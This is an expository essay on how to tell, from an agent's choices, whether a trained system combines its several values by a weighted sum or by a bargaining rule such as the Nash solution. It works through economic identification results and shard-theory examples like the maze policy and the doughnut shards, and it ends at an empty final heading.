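# Behavioural tests for telling weighted sums from bargaining in learned agents

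## Weighted sums and bargaining as ways to combine several values

An agent has several values when its choices promote more than one thing. A delivery robot, for example, might favour both speed and the safety of passers-by. On a crowded street, it has to give up some of one to get more of the other. It can decide how much by using a weighted sum, which gives each value a fixed weight, adds up the results for each option, and selects the option with the highest total. It can also use a bargaining solution, which chooses as if the values were parties to a negotiation, each with something to lose if they reached no agreement. Economists have studied bargaining solutions since 1950, and philosophers have applied them to people who are undecided between moral theories.

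Weighted sums and bargaining rules can lead to the same choices for a long time and then to different ones. A weighted sum with fixed weights can give up one value entirely once another becomes easy enough to satisfy. The best-known bargaining solution never does this if some available option would leave every value better off than no deal. Knowing which kind of rule a trained system's choices follow could therefore help predict what it will do in a new situation.

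### Values and training rewards

From here on, a value is one of the several things an agent's choices promote, and a utility function u_i represents it by giving a number to each outcome. The utilities must be cardinal, which means that the differences between the numbers are meaningful as well as their order, so an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth exactly as much as a sure 5.

In reinforcement learning, a program scores the agent's behaviour with a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that the reward function should not be read as the agent's utility function. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to each other, whereas reward, in Turner's phrase, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner also makes the stronger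 claim that agents trained this way will not come to care primarily about reward itself. That is disputable, especially for language models, which have already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins. But even if the stronger claim is wrong, the difference between reward and utility means that nobody can infer an agent's values from its reward function alone.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which in training always lay in the top-right 5×5 corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained policy (the learned mapping from situations to actions) went to the cheese in some mazes, but in others it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Training on one reward had produced two goals, which had always led to the same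 part of the maze during training.

In about 5,000 mazes where the policy had to turn towards either the cheese or the corner, a regression on three distances (from the corner to the cheese, and from the decision point to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line) predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps, so the cheese seems to influence the policy more when it is close by on the screen. This is decent evidence that the policy has more than one value and that context changes how much influence each has. It doesn't show how the policy combines them, because a regression adds up weighted features whatever the network is doing inside.

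### The rules

Suppose an agent with n values faces some options. Each option gives a list of utilities (u_1, ..., u_n), and the set of all the lists on offer is the feasible set. A weighted sum picks the option with the largest

w_1·u_1 + w_2·u_2 + ... + w_n·u_n,

where the weights w_i stay the same from one problem to the next. The usual argument for adding is a theorem of John Harsanyi. If the combined preference obeys the axioms of expected utility, and is indifferent whenever every separate value is indifferent, then it must be a weighted sum of the separate utilities. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out, the theorem leaves open how to choose the weights.

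A bargaining solution needs one more ingredient, the disagreement point (d_1, ..., d_n), which lists what each value would get if no deal came about. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed that two rational parties would settle on the option that maximises the product of their gains over that point:

(u_1 − d_1)·(u_2 − d_2).

The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, and it works for any number of parties. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) sets out a general version in which each gain is raised to an exponent. The exponent is a bargaining weight, so a value with a larger exponent has more influence. When all the exponents are equal, the result is the plain Nash solution.

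Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who each own a few small goods, and he lists what every item is worth to each man. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at only 1, so if Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. An agent that added the two utilities with equal weights would therefore leave the ball with Bill, while the Nash solution gives it to Jack, who gains less from the deal. Nash treated the units of the two men's utilities as arbitrary, so for him the total of 18 has no meaning.

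That attitude to units is one of four conditions from which the product follows. In plain words:

- The agreement wastes nothing. If another available option is better for both parties, the parties do not settle for less.
- Parties in interchangeable positions gain equally.
- Striking out options that the parties did not choose leaves the agreement where it was. (This is option-set independence. It also covers the reverse case, adding options that go unchosen.)
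- Multiplying one party's utilities by a positive constant, and its disagreement utility with them, leaves the choice unchanged. (This is scale invariance.)

The condition on scale comes from Nash's utility theory, which fixes each party's utilities only up to a change of zero and unit. Nash did not list it among his assumptions. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) explains that if the original unit had no intrinsic meaning, the same problem drawn on two scales is still one problem and should have one solution.

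An equal-weighted sum meets every condition on this list except scale invariance. Whether that counts against it depends on what the numbers represent. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of an indivisible item that one agent values at $100 and another at $50. If the figures record willingness to pay, it seems reasonable to give the item to the first agent. Scale invariance rules out using this difference in willingness to pay, because it requires the same decision as if both would pay $50.

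A normalised weighted sum falls between a plain weighted sum and bargaining. It rescales each value to a common range before adding, for instance by dividing each gain by the largest gain that value could get in the problem at hand. *Rational Bargaining* derives a rule of this type, the relative utilitarian solution, from axioms that include scale invariance. An agent's choices can therefore be independent of the units of its values even if it is using a weighted sum.

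Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their solution gives every value the same share of its best attainable gain, and makes that share as large as the options allow. It satisfies scale invariance but not option-set independence, so an option that isn't chosen can still affect the outcome by setting the best attainable gain for one of the values.

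### One choice settles nothing

Take an agent with two values and three options, each written as (u_1, u_2):

X = (7, 3.5), Y = (5.5, 5.5), Z = (3.5, 7).

The disagreement point is (0, 0). With equal weights, the sums are 10.5, 11 and 10.5, so a weighted sum picks Y. The Nash products are 24.5, 30.25 and 24.5, so the Nash solution is also Y. The best attainable gain is 7 for each value, and Y gives both values 5.5/7 of that gain, or about 79%, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is Y too. The normalised sum also picks Y.

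The agent's choice of Y narrows down its weights but does not show which rule it uses. If the agent maximises a weighted sum, the ratio w_1/w_2 must lie between 3/4 and 4/3. If it maximises a Nash product whose exponents sum to 1, the exponent on the first value must lie between roughly 0.35 and 0.65. A choice of X would not distinguish the rules either, since a heavier weight on the first value produces it under both.

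The trouble is general. When the agent can also randomise between options, the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. On such a set, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes, every outcome on the efficient frontier maximises some weighted sum. The Nash outcome lies on that frontier, so some set of weights always reproduces it, and these weights have a simple form:

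w_i = 1/(u_i − d_i), with u_i taken at the Nash outcome.

The reason is in Nash's proof. He sets the disagreement point at zero and rescales both utilities so that the product-maximising outcome is at (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have u_1 + u_2 greater than 2. If one did, some mixture of it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not be the maximum. The Nash outcome therefore also has the largest unweighted sum on the new scale, where each player's gain is divided by that player's gain at the solution. In the barter, this gives weights of 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack. With these weights, the ball is worth 2/12 to Bill and 1/5 to Jack, so it goes to Jack.

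For any one problem, then, a Nash bargainer is a weighted adder with suitably chosen weights. What separates them is that the bargainer's weights come out of the problem and change when it does. At Y both weights are 1/5.5, which is why an equal-weighted sum agrees. Now give the same agent a second menu on which the first value is much easier to satisfy, with the disagreement point still at (0, 0):

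| Option | Utilities | Equal-weighted sum | Nash product | Sum of shares of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (7, 3.5) | 10.5 | 24.5 | 1.50 |
| Y | (5.5, 5.5) | 11 | 30.25 | 1.57 |
| Z | (3.5, 7) | 10.5 | 24.5 | 1.50 |
| P | (12, 1) | 13 | 12 | 1.25 |
| Q | (8, 3) | 11 | 24 | 1.42 |
| R | (2, 4) | 6 | 8 | 1.17 |

The equal-weighted sum picks P from P, Q and R, while the Nash solution picks Q. An agent that picks Y from the first menu and then Q from this one is not maximising any fixed weighted sum of these two utilities, because picking Y requires w_1/w_2 to be above 3/4 and picking Q over P requires it to be below 1/2. The agent may not be bargaining either, since the normalised sum in the last column also picks Y and then Q. The inference also depends on knowing the utilities, which an observer of a real network is not given.

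Choosing Y and then Q is also inefficient. If utilities add across the two decisions, the agent ends with 13.5 for the first value and 8.5 for the second. Taking Z from the first menu, then P with probability 3/4 and Q otherwise from the second, would have given expected totals of 14.5 and 8.5, which is better for the first value and no worse for the second. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* makes the same point about separate players: if utilities are additive across decisions, an efficient overall outcome requires everyone to maximise the same weighted sum, and choices that trade utilities off at different rates miss gains from trade.

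An agent could collect those gains by bargaining once among its values over all its future decisions. It would then behave like an agent that maximises a weighted sum, and its later choices would not reveal that the weights came from a bargain. Behavioural tests can therefore at best detect bargaining that is repeated for each problem.

### Shards

In alignment research, the question arises most directly from shard theory, a proposal about how training produces values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, summarises the original version by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. In this version, human values are "shards", which are influences on decisions that past reinforcement has formed and particular contexts activate. For example, when a friend's smile triggers reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it,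 and the person is then drawn towards friendship in similar situations. Proponents expect trained networks to develop shards in the same way, and the maze policy's attraction to nearby cheese fits this description.

David Udell's 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, added game theory to the account. Simple shards are little more than reflexes, but Udell suggested modelling large and capable ones as players in a negotiation. In his example, a person turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more egotistical. The person's other shards foresee that the egotistical shard would grow stronger there, and they block the move while they still can. Udell also wrote that under perfect negotiation the shards together would come to resemble a maximiser of one blended utility function. That fits the arithmetic above, but it makes the theory harder to test, because successful bargaining is hard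 to distinguish from a weighted sum.

One reader of Udell's overview replied that the law-school story is no better evidence for negotiating shards than for rival accounts, since any agent with goals has reason to avoid experiences that would change them, whether or not it contains a coalition. The objection seems right, because a single choice, such as refusing law school, is compatible with several accounts of how an agent combines its values.

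*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* attempts to quantify shards' bidding power, using the example of an agent with one shard that likes doughnuts and another that likes being thin. Each shard's bidding power depends on the surroundings: the doughnut shard has 10 bids to the other's 1 when there is a doughnut in the room, and 1 to the other's 10 when there is a mirror. The post leaves open whether bids from several contexts add or multiply. With one doughnut in the room and another next door (a context worth 5), the doughnut shard would have 15 bids under addition and 50 under multiplication.

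When a commenter asked what the model predicts, the post's author used the example of a maze agent with a cheese shard and a corner shard. The model would fail if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's moves, or if the only function that did was a list of every situation and the agent's move in it. Mini and colleagues' regression is partial evidence that the model passes this test. But the test only checks whether influence shifts with context, so a weighted sum whose weights respond to nearby cheese would pass as easily as a bargain. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to hold the cues fixed and vary the things a bargain depends on, namely the available options and what each value gets if there is no deal.

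## What choices can reveal when the values are hidden

An agent that picks Y from the first menu and then Q from the second is not maximising a fixed weighted sum of the utilities in the table. But an observer of a real network has no such table and can suppose that the values have other utility functions. If each value's true utility is the logarithm of the number in the table, the same choices maximise an equal-weighted sum. That sum is 3.41 for Y and 3.20 for both X and Z on the first menu, and 3.18 for Q, 2.48 for P and 2.08 for R on the second.

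The trick is general. With the disagreement point at (0, 0),

log(u_1·u_2) = log u_1 + log u_2,

so whatever maximises the Nash product also maximises the sum of the logarithms. If the product has exponents, they become the weights in the sum. In the other direction, exponentials turn any weighted sum into a product. While the disagreement point stays at zero, then, "this agent bargains" and "this agent adds" can be two descriptions of the same choices with different utilities attached. The two descriptions imply different attitudes to gambles, which is why lotteries can help to settle which utilities are the right ones.

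### Dividing a sum of money

Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, worked out how much ambiguity there is in a simple conflict, the division of money. Their parties are people, but the same mathematics applies to values inside one agent that compete for a budget or for hours of its time, provided each value depends only on its own share. The observer knows how much there was to divide, how much each party received, and what each would have had without an agreement. The observer does not know the parties' utility functions and assumes only that they are increasing and strictly concave, meaning that more is always better but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

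Chambers and Echenique compared three theories of how parties divide money. The utilitarian theory maximises the equally weighted sum of utilities, and the Nash theory applies the Nash solution. The max-min theory makes the smallest gain as large as possible, which here means that all parties gain equally. When the disagreement point is fixed and the same for every party, the three theories fit exactly the same data.

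All three theories fit the data if and only if the data are co-monotonic, meaning that whenever one party gets more in one case than in another, every other party does too, and if one party gets nothing, they all get nothing. The divisions (1, 2) and (3, 6) meet this condition. The divisions (2, 1) and (1, 8) refute all three theories because the first party gets less in the second case while the other gets more.

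Maximising the sum requires this because the division has to equalise the parties' marginal utilities (what each would gain from one more small unit). Otherwise, moving some money would raise the total. If one party's share is larger in another case, its marginal utility is lower there, so everyone's must be lower. With strictly concave utilities, that means everyone has more. Max-min requires it because it makes the parties' utilities equal, so they can only rise together. The argument depends on smooth utility functions that are infinitely steep at zero, which keeps any party from ending up with nothing while the others have something.

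More surprisingly, the converse also holds. Any co-monotonic data fit all three theories, with the same utility functions each time. The proof constructs utilities for which the parties have equal utility and equal marginal utility at every observed division. For example, if the observed divisions are (1, 2) and (3, 6), both marginal utilities can be 3 at the first division and 1 at the second. Between the two divisions, the first party gains 2 units, so its utility can rise by any amount between 2 and 6, depending on how the curve bends. The second party gains 4 units, so its utility can rise by any amount between 4 and 12. Both utilities can therefore rise by 5. The curves below the first division can also be chosen so that both utilities rise from 0 to 7, which makes the utilities (7, 7) at the first division and (12, 12) at the second.

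These two divisions are now the best under every theory:

- Shifting money from one party to the other cannot raise the total, because the marginal utilities are equal and the curves are concave.
- If no other division has a larger total, none can leave both parties above 7 (or above 12), so the smallest utility is as large as possible.
- The product of two numbers with a given total is largest when they are equal, so the Nash product is at its maximum too.

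An observer therefore can't tell the theories apart even by asking which one needs the more plausible utilities. Chambers and Echenique credit an anonymous referee with showing that the same utilities work for every rule that applies one increasing, concave function to each party's utility and adds up the results. They add that their proof covers the wider class of rules that treat the parties' utilities symmetrically, reward increases and do not favour unequal mixtures over equal ones. A hidden utility multiplied by a weight is another hidden utility, so the weighted versions of the rules also predict only co-monotonicity.

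Without the assumption of strict concavity, the utilities could be linear, and the utilitarian theory would have no testable content. If linear utilities had equal slopes, every division of the same money would give the same total utility, so any choice would fit the theory.

The theorem covers one divisible resource, but in many conflicts between an agent's values, a single option can serve several values at once. The logarithm argument still applies to any set of options where all the gains are positive, including the two menus above.

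### Letting the disagreement point vary

The ambiguity disappears once the observer has cases with different disagreement points. The utilitarian sum does not include what a party would have had without a deal, so that theory can still be tested by co-monotonicity alone, as long as everyone ends up above the disagreement point. In the Nash theory, each party contributes log(u_i(x_i) − u_i(d_i)), where x_i is its share and d_i is now an amount of money. This term changes shape whenever d_i changes, so no single set of substitute utilities works for all the cases.

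Suppose an agent divides 10 units between two values, and each value's utility is its number of units. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash product is x_1·(10 − x_1), which is largest at (5, 5). With a disagreement point of (4, 0), it is (x_1 − 4)·(10 − x_1), which is largest at (7, 3). One share has risen while the other has fallen, so the data are not co-monotonic. No sum of strictly concave utilities can produce both divisions, because such a sum has only one best way to divide 10 units. An agent that maximised such a sum and chose (5, 5) the first time would choose it again, since (5, 5) still gives both values more than they would get without a deal.

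The example works only if (5, 5) remains acceptable. If the first value's disagreement amount were 6, a utilitarian agent that had to respect it would also move, to (6, 4). The example also doesn't single out the Nash solution. Each value gains 3 at (7, 3), so the max-min theory picks the same division, as does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

A sum can also produce this result if each value's utility depends on its improvement over the disagreement amount, u_i(x_i − d_i). An agent that adds two identical concave utilities of this form will split the surplus equally, choosing (5, 5) in the first case and (7, 3) in the second. Chambers and Echenique point out in a footnote that this variant is mathematically the same as the fixed-disagreement problem. It seems a serious possibility for a learned agent, because training could easily produce values that respond to improvements over a baseline.

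Data pass their test of the Nash theory, Proposition 10, if each amount in the data can be assigned a utility and a marginal utility that meet two conditions. First, each party's numbers must describe an increasing, concave curve. Second, at every observed division, marginal utility divided by the gain over disagreement must be the same for all parties. In the 10-unit example, this ratio is 1/5 for both parties in the first case and 1/3 for both in the second, so the data pass.

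Data can also be inconsistent with bargaining. Suppose that raising the first value's disagreement amount from 0 to 2 moved the division from (5, 5) to (4, 6). The first value's gain would shrink and its marginal utility would not fall, so its ratio of marginal utility to gain would rise. The second value's gain would grow and its marginal utility would not rise, so its ratio would fall. No concave utilities make the two ratios equal in both cases.

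The condition is harder to check than co-monotonicity because it involves products of unknown utilities and unknown marginal utilities. Chambers and Echenique write that Andrés Carvajal and Natalia González had already found a version of the condition and used an algorithm from algebra to eliminate the unknowns, leaving conditions on the data alone.

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Nash bargained consumption decisions*, ran a similar test in the laboratory. Students at the University of Leuven each picked a drink and a snack, then spent tokens on the two under nine different sets of prices and budgets. They then made the nine decisions again in random pairs, with 10 tokens more than their two budgets combined. If either student refused the joint decision, both would get what they had chosen alone, so the experimenters knew the disagreement point.

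Of the 58 pairs, 48 agreed every time. With a small allowance for error, nearly all of these 48 passed a test of efficiency, meaning that there were utility functions for the two students under which no joint decision could be improved for one without hurting the other. Many rules besides the Nash solution also produce efficient decisions. The Nash test also requires the ratio of the students' marginal utilities of money to equal the ratio of their gains. This is difficult to check exactly, so Cherchye and colleagues used one test that was slightly too strict and another that was slightly too lenient, and the two had similar pass rates. The Nash theory can therefore be tested on as few as nine decisions per pair, without assuming a particular form for the utilities, if the fallback is recorded.

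### When the disagreement point is hidden as well

It is harder to record what a network's values would get without a deal than it was to record the students' choices in the Leuven experiment. *Learning From a Piece of Pie* (Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer, 2011) studies what can still be tested when two players divide a "pie" and the observer knows neither their utilities nor their disagreement utilities. Without assumptions about how both vary from case to case, every efficient outcome fits the Nash solution.

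The proof sets each player's disagreement utility equal to its utility at the observed outcome. Every other outcome then leaves at least one player worse off than no deal, so the observed outcome is the only possible agreement. For example, suppose an agent picks P = (12, 1) from the second menu, as the equal-weighted sum does. If the disagreement point is (12, 1), Q and R each leave the first value worse off than no deal, so P is the only possible agreement. This method works even when the utilities are known, and it works for any other theory in which no party accepts less than its disagreement utility. A shard theorist who worked out the no-deal outcome after seeing the behaviour could therefore explain any choice as a bargain.

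Chiappori and colleagues restore testability with "exclusion restrictions", which are assumptions that some variables have no effect on some parts of the problem. They assume that the size of the pie does not affect the disagreement utilities, and that each player has at least one variable that affects only that player. The first prediction is that both players get more when the pie grows. If the first player's variable changes in that player's favour, the pie would have to grow by some amount to leave the second player no worse off. The second prediction is that this amount can depend on the first player's share and variable, but not on anything specific to the second player.

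With linear utilities, the first value's Nash share is half of (y + d_1 − d_2), where y is the size of the pie. In the 10-unit example, raising d_1 from 0 to 4 reduced the second value's share by 2 units, from 5 to 3. If the pie also grows by 4, to 14, the division is (9, 5) and the second value gets 5 units again. If d_2 were 2 throughout, the second value would start with 6 units, and enlarging the pie by 4 would again exactly offset the rise in d_1.

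These predictions don't distinguish bargaining from adding. Chiappori and colleagues show that the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian (equal-gain) solutions all satisfy them, with or without weights, and that any behaviour that fits one of these solutions also fits the others with different utilities. Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution behaves differently. This is consistent with the (5, 5) and (7, 3) result because the assumptions here are weaker. A variable that changes a player's disagreement utility may also change that player's utility from an agreement, and a utilitarian sum would respond to the change in utility from an agreement. For the same reason, a player's share need not even rise when its disagreement utility does, as Chiappori and Donni note in an earlier version of the paper, *Learning from a Piece of Pie* (2006).

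The doughnut shard from the previous section could have this problem. Putting a doughnut in the room might improve what the shard would get without a deal, and the sight of it might also strengthen the shard's influence. If the agent then eats more doughnuts, either effect could be responsible.

Chiappori and colleagues give two solutions. The first is to find variables that affect only the disagreement utilities. With these, an observer can recover both players' utility functions, apart from the choice of zero and unit, without offering the players any gambles. Such variables would not change the division that maximises a utilitarian sum. The second solution is to know one player's utility and disagreement utility already. An economist might assume, for example, that a firm bargaining with a union wants only profit. The division of the pie then reveals how the union's gain depends on its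 share, up to a change of units.

Guessing the utilities is risky, though much of the earlier empirical work assumed they were linear. Suppose the first value's utility is the square root of its units, and the second's is linear. A Nash bargainer then divides the 10 units as (3.3, 6.7) when the disagreement point is (0, 0), and as (6.8, 3.2) when it is (4, 0). An observer who assumed linear utilities would expect (5, 5) and (7, 3), and would wrongly conclude that the agent was not a Nash bargainer. The first value's share still rises when its disagreement amount does, so the direction of the change is better evidence than the exact division.

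### Choosing a fallback

Economists have also found conditions on behaviour that identify particular bargaining solutions. Daley and Sadowski (2025), in *Risk Sharing and Strategic Choice*, consider two farmers who each choose a crop and then agree on how to share the harvest. An observer sees which crop each farmer prefers, given the other's crop, and whether each would rather share or farm alone, but not the agreement. If the farmers reach no agreement, each keeps their own crop, so choosing a crop also sets a disagreement point. A crop that does well in dry years makes the joint harvest safer when the neighbour's crop needs rain, while a crop that is safer on its own strengthens the farmer's position in the negotiation. How a farmer trades off a safer joint harvest against a stronger position depends on the sharing rule. Daley and Sadowski prove that, with enough such choices, only one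 rule and one level of risk aversion fit.

The proof relies on a good deal of structure. Six conditions on the farmers' choices together imply that sharing is efficient and that both farmers have the same constant relative risk aversion, meaning the same attitude to gambles over a given proportion of their wealth. Daley and Sadowski's *Supplement to “Risk Sharing and Strategic Choice”* (2025) then adds conditions that pick out each solution:

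- For the Nash solution there are two. When the possible gains are very small, each farmer values the deal like a share halfway between the worst and the best that both would accept. And if a random draw between the old fallback and the agreed outcome replaces the fallback, the agreement stays the same. (In the 10-unit example, the point halfway between (4, 0) and (7, 3) is (5.5, 1.5), and the Nash division from there is still (7, 3).)
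- For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, suppose one farmer finds the deal exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best acceptable deal with probability p and the fallback otherwise. The other farmer must then be indifferent at the same p.
- For the egalitarian solution, an even chance of one's own share in the deal or the other farmer's fallback must be worth the same to both farmers.

The identification result does not carry over easily to a trained network, because there is no obvious sense in which each of its values chooses its own fallback. The extra conditions are more useful. An experimenter who controls an agent's fallbacks could in principle check these conditions, but would need to offer the agent gambles over each value's outcomes as well as change the disagreement point.

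A valid test therefore needs either an independent measure of each value's cardinal utility or controlled changes to the disagreement point that leave the options, and what each value gets from them, unchanged. Chambers and Echenique point out that when the utilities are known, each of their three theories makes predictions that the others do not. Recording more choices is no substitute, because co-monotonic divisions from a fixed disagreement point fit all three theories no matter how many are recorded.

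## Rescaling one value

Suppose an experimenter can make the options on the first menu matter more or less to the second value, so that all its utilities are multiplied by a positive number c. The options become

X = (7, 3.5c), Y = (5.5, 5.5c), Z = (3.5, 7c),

and the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). With equal weights, Z has a larger sum than Y when 3.5 + 7c > 5.5 + 5.5c, which means when c is above 4/3. The Nash products are 24.5c, 30.25c and 24.5c, so the Nash solution is Y for every c.

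The same algebra works for any menu. If c multiplies both u_2 and d_2, the second value's gain becomes c·u_2 − c·d_2 = c·(u_2 − d_2). This multiplies every option's Nash product by c (or by c^β if the second value has a bargaining weight of β), so the options stay in the same order. In a weighted sum, the second term becomes w_2·c·u_2, which is the same as changing the weight from w_2 to c·w_2.

The experimenter has to rescale the disagreement utility as well. If the disagreement point is (0, 2), the Nash solution is still Y, with a product of 5.5 × 3.5 = 19.25, against 17.5 for Z. Suppose the experimenter halves every option's utility for the second value but leaves the disagreement utility at 2. Y's product drops to 5.5 × 0.75, or about 4.1, while Z's is 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25. A Nash bargainer would switch to Z and seem to fail the test. This problem doesn't arise when the disagreement point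 is zero, because rescaling zero leaves it unchanged.

An agent that does respond to the rescaling is not necessarily adding. This is the menu when c = 2:

| Option | Utilities | Equal-weighted sum | Nash product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (7, 7) | 14 | 49 | 7 |
| Y | (5.5, 11) | 16.5 | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| Z | (3.5, 14) | 17.5 | 49 | 3.5 |

After the rescaling, the sum picks Z, but the max-min solution picks X. The second value now scores high under every option, so the max-min solution favours the first. Both rules violate scale invariance, but the rescaling shifts their choices in opposite directions.

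### Units, stakes and weights

Three different changes can all look like "multiplying the second value by c":

| Change | Example for a delivery robot | Fixed weighted sum | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Reporting the same safety margins in centimetres instead of metres | Same choice | Same choice |
| Stakes | Every route now protects twice as many passers-by | Moves towards safety | Same choice |
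| Weight | Further training makes the robot care more about safety | Moves towards safety | Moves towards safety |

A change of units affects only how the value is described. An agent that adds utilities will make the same choices as before, and an observer who uses the new numbers will infer a smaller weight, w_2/c. If the robot changes its route, it is reacting to the numbers rather than what they represent. Since an agent that adds utilities also passes this version of the test, passing it is not evidence of bargaining.

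Changing a weight changes the agent itself, and can change its choice under either rule. On the original menu, a Nash bargainer switches from Y to Z once the second value has about 1.9 times the bargaining weight of the first. Rescaling a reward during training also counts as changing the agent, because it can produce a different policy.

Only changing the stakes separates the two rules, and this is the hardest change to make without changing anything else. In Mini and colleagues' maze experiments, the cheese seemed to have more influence when it was close by on the screen. If a larger amount of something is also a stronger cue, raising the stakes also raises the weight, and a Nash bargainer may switch to Z. The experimenter therefore has to keep the cues as similar as possible while changing what the options deliver.

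### Splitting a budget

Giving the agent a budget to spend on two values and varying their prices is a finer test than offering it a menu of three options. Suppose the budget is 12 units, each value's utility is the amount it receives, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). An agent that maximises an equal-weighted sum spends the whole budget on whichever value is cheaper. If the first value costs 1 per unit and the second costs 2, it ends at (12, 0). If the prices are swapped, it ends at (0, 12).

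The Nash solution spends 6 on each value both times and ends at (6, 3) and then (3, 6). With bargaining weights that sum to 1, each value's share of the spending equals its bargaining weight, whatever the prices. This is scale invariance again. Doubling the second value's price halves what any given spending buys for it, which is the same as setting c to 1/2. (If the disagreement amounts are not zero, the agent first buys each value its disagreement amount and splits only the remainder in constant shares.)

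Economists use this task to study generosity. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, had people divide money between themselves and someone else at varying prices. A 2005 working-paper version of the study summarises each person's choices with a constant-elasticity function. Applied to two values that receive amounts x_1 and x_2, it is

U = [α·x_1^ρ + (1 − α)·x_2^ρ]^(1/ρ).

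Here α is the weight on the first value, and ρ determines how the agent responds to prices. Maximising U within the budget gives

(spending on first)/(spending on second) = (α/(1 − α))^(1/(1−ρ)) · (p_2/p_1)^(ρ/(1−ρ)),

where p_1 and p_2 are the prices. When ρ is 0, the exponent on the price ratio is 0 and prices have no effect on the shares. With equal weights and a second value that costs twice as much as the first, the function gives these results:

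| ρ | Matching rule if utilities are linear | Share of budget spent on the first value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighted sum | 100% |
| 0.5 | | 67% |
| 0.1 | | 52% |
| 0 (as a limit) | Nash product | 50% |
| −1 | | 41% |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Max-min | 33% |

In the working paper, 76 Berkeley students each made 50 decisions. Fisman and colleagues first checked whether any stable utility function could explain a student's choices, using a score that equals 1 when the choices never contradict each other. Fifty-four students scored above 0.90, while simulated students who chose at random averaged 0.60. With only eight budgets, random choosers averaged 0.91, so in a short version of the task, noise could easily look like consistent preferences.

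They then estimated ρ for the 45 students who were reasonably consistent and not almost entirely selfish. Two had a ρ close to 1, five were close to 0, 22 fell between 0.1 and 0.9, 14 were moderately negative, and two had very low values. A test with only two categories, adder and Nash bargainer, would have failed to classify most of them, and there is no obvious reason to expect trained networks to fit those categories better.

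The estimate of ρ is also less informative when one weight is much larger than the other. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), an experiment with MBA students, notes that the ρ estimated in earlier work on Yale law students partly reflected selfishness, since 78% of them put a weight above 0.6 on their own income. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which gave budget tasks to a language model, notes that the task cannot distinguish a ρ of 1 from anything higher, since in either case the agent puts the whole budget into one option.

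A more serious problem is that ρ can reflect the shape of the agent's utilities as well as the rule for combining them. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) points out that the outer exponent, 1/ρ, has no effect on predicted choices. For a positive ρ, this leaves a weighted sum of x_1^ρ and x_2^ρ, two utilities with diminishing returns. An agent that adds such utilities with ρ = 0.1 spends 52% on the cheaper value in the example above, while a Nash bargainer spends 50%. Noisy data would hardly distinguish the two agents. If the utilities are logarithms, an agent that adds them makes the same choices as the Nash bargainer.

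One way around this is to rescale chances instead of amounts. The idea comes from the binary lottery games in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982). Each player has a large and a small prize, and the two bargain over their chances of winning the large ones. If the small prize has a utility of 0 and the large prize has a utility of 1, a player's expected utility is their chance of winning the large prize, however they feel about money.

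An experimenter could adapt this by giving the second value its outcome with probability q and its disagreement outcome otherwise. If the agent follows expected utility, this multiplies the second value's gain by q, whatever the shape of its utility function. If both prices are 1 and q is 1/2, a Nash bargainer with equal bargaining weights still spends 50% on each value. The adder with ρ = 0.1 now spends 68% on the first, because halving the probability halves the second term of its sum, while doubling the price barely changes that term. An agent that ignores prices but responds strongly to probabilities is probably adding utilities with steeply diminishing returns.

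### The normalised sum

Even when the stakes are changed cleanly, the rescaling test has one important false positive: an agent that divides each value's gains by that value's largest gain, then adds the results. Multiplying the second value by c changes its largest gain from 7 to 7c and scales its other gains equally, so each option still gives it the same share of its largest gain. The totals remain 1.50 for X, 1.57 for Y and 1.50 for Z, and the agent picks Y at every scale. An agent that passes the test may therefore be a Nash bargainer or a normalising adder. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also passes.

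The imitation works only if the agent normalises afresh for each menu. Suppose it learned during training that each value's gains usually go up to 7, and it always divides by 7. When c = 2, the normalised totals are 2 for X, 2.36 for Y and 2.5 for Z, so it switches to Z, as a plain weighted sum would. For a network, dividing by a fixed range seems simpler than finding the best option for each value before every choice. But a network that compares options side by side could find those best options, so an experimenter can't rule out per-menu normalisation in advance.

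The budget task offers a partial test for normalisation. A value gains most when it gets the whole budget, so dividing its gain by that maximum gives its share of the spending. These shares always add up to 1, so an equally weighted normalised sum is indifferent between all ways of spending the budget, while an unequally weighted one spends everything on the value with the larger weight, whatever the prices. A steady split such as 60:40 would count against an unequally weighted normalised sum, but an equally weighted one could still produce it through an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Adding options that raise one value's largest gain is a more direct way to detect normalisation.

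### Bargainers who fail the test

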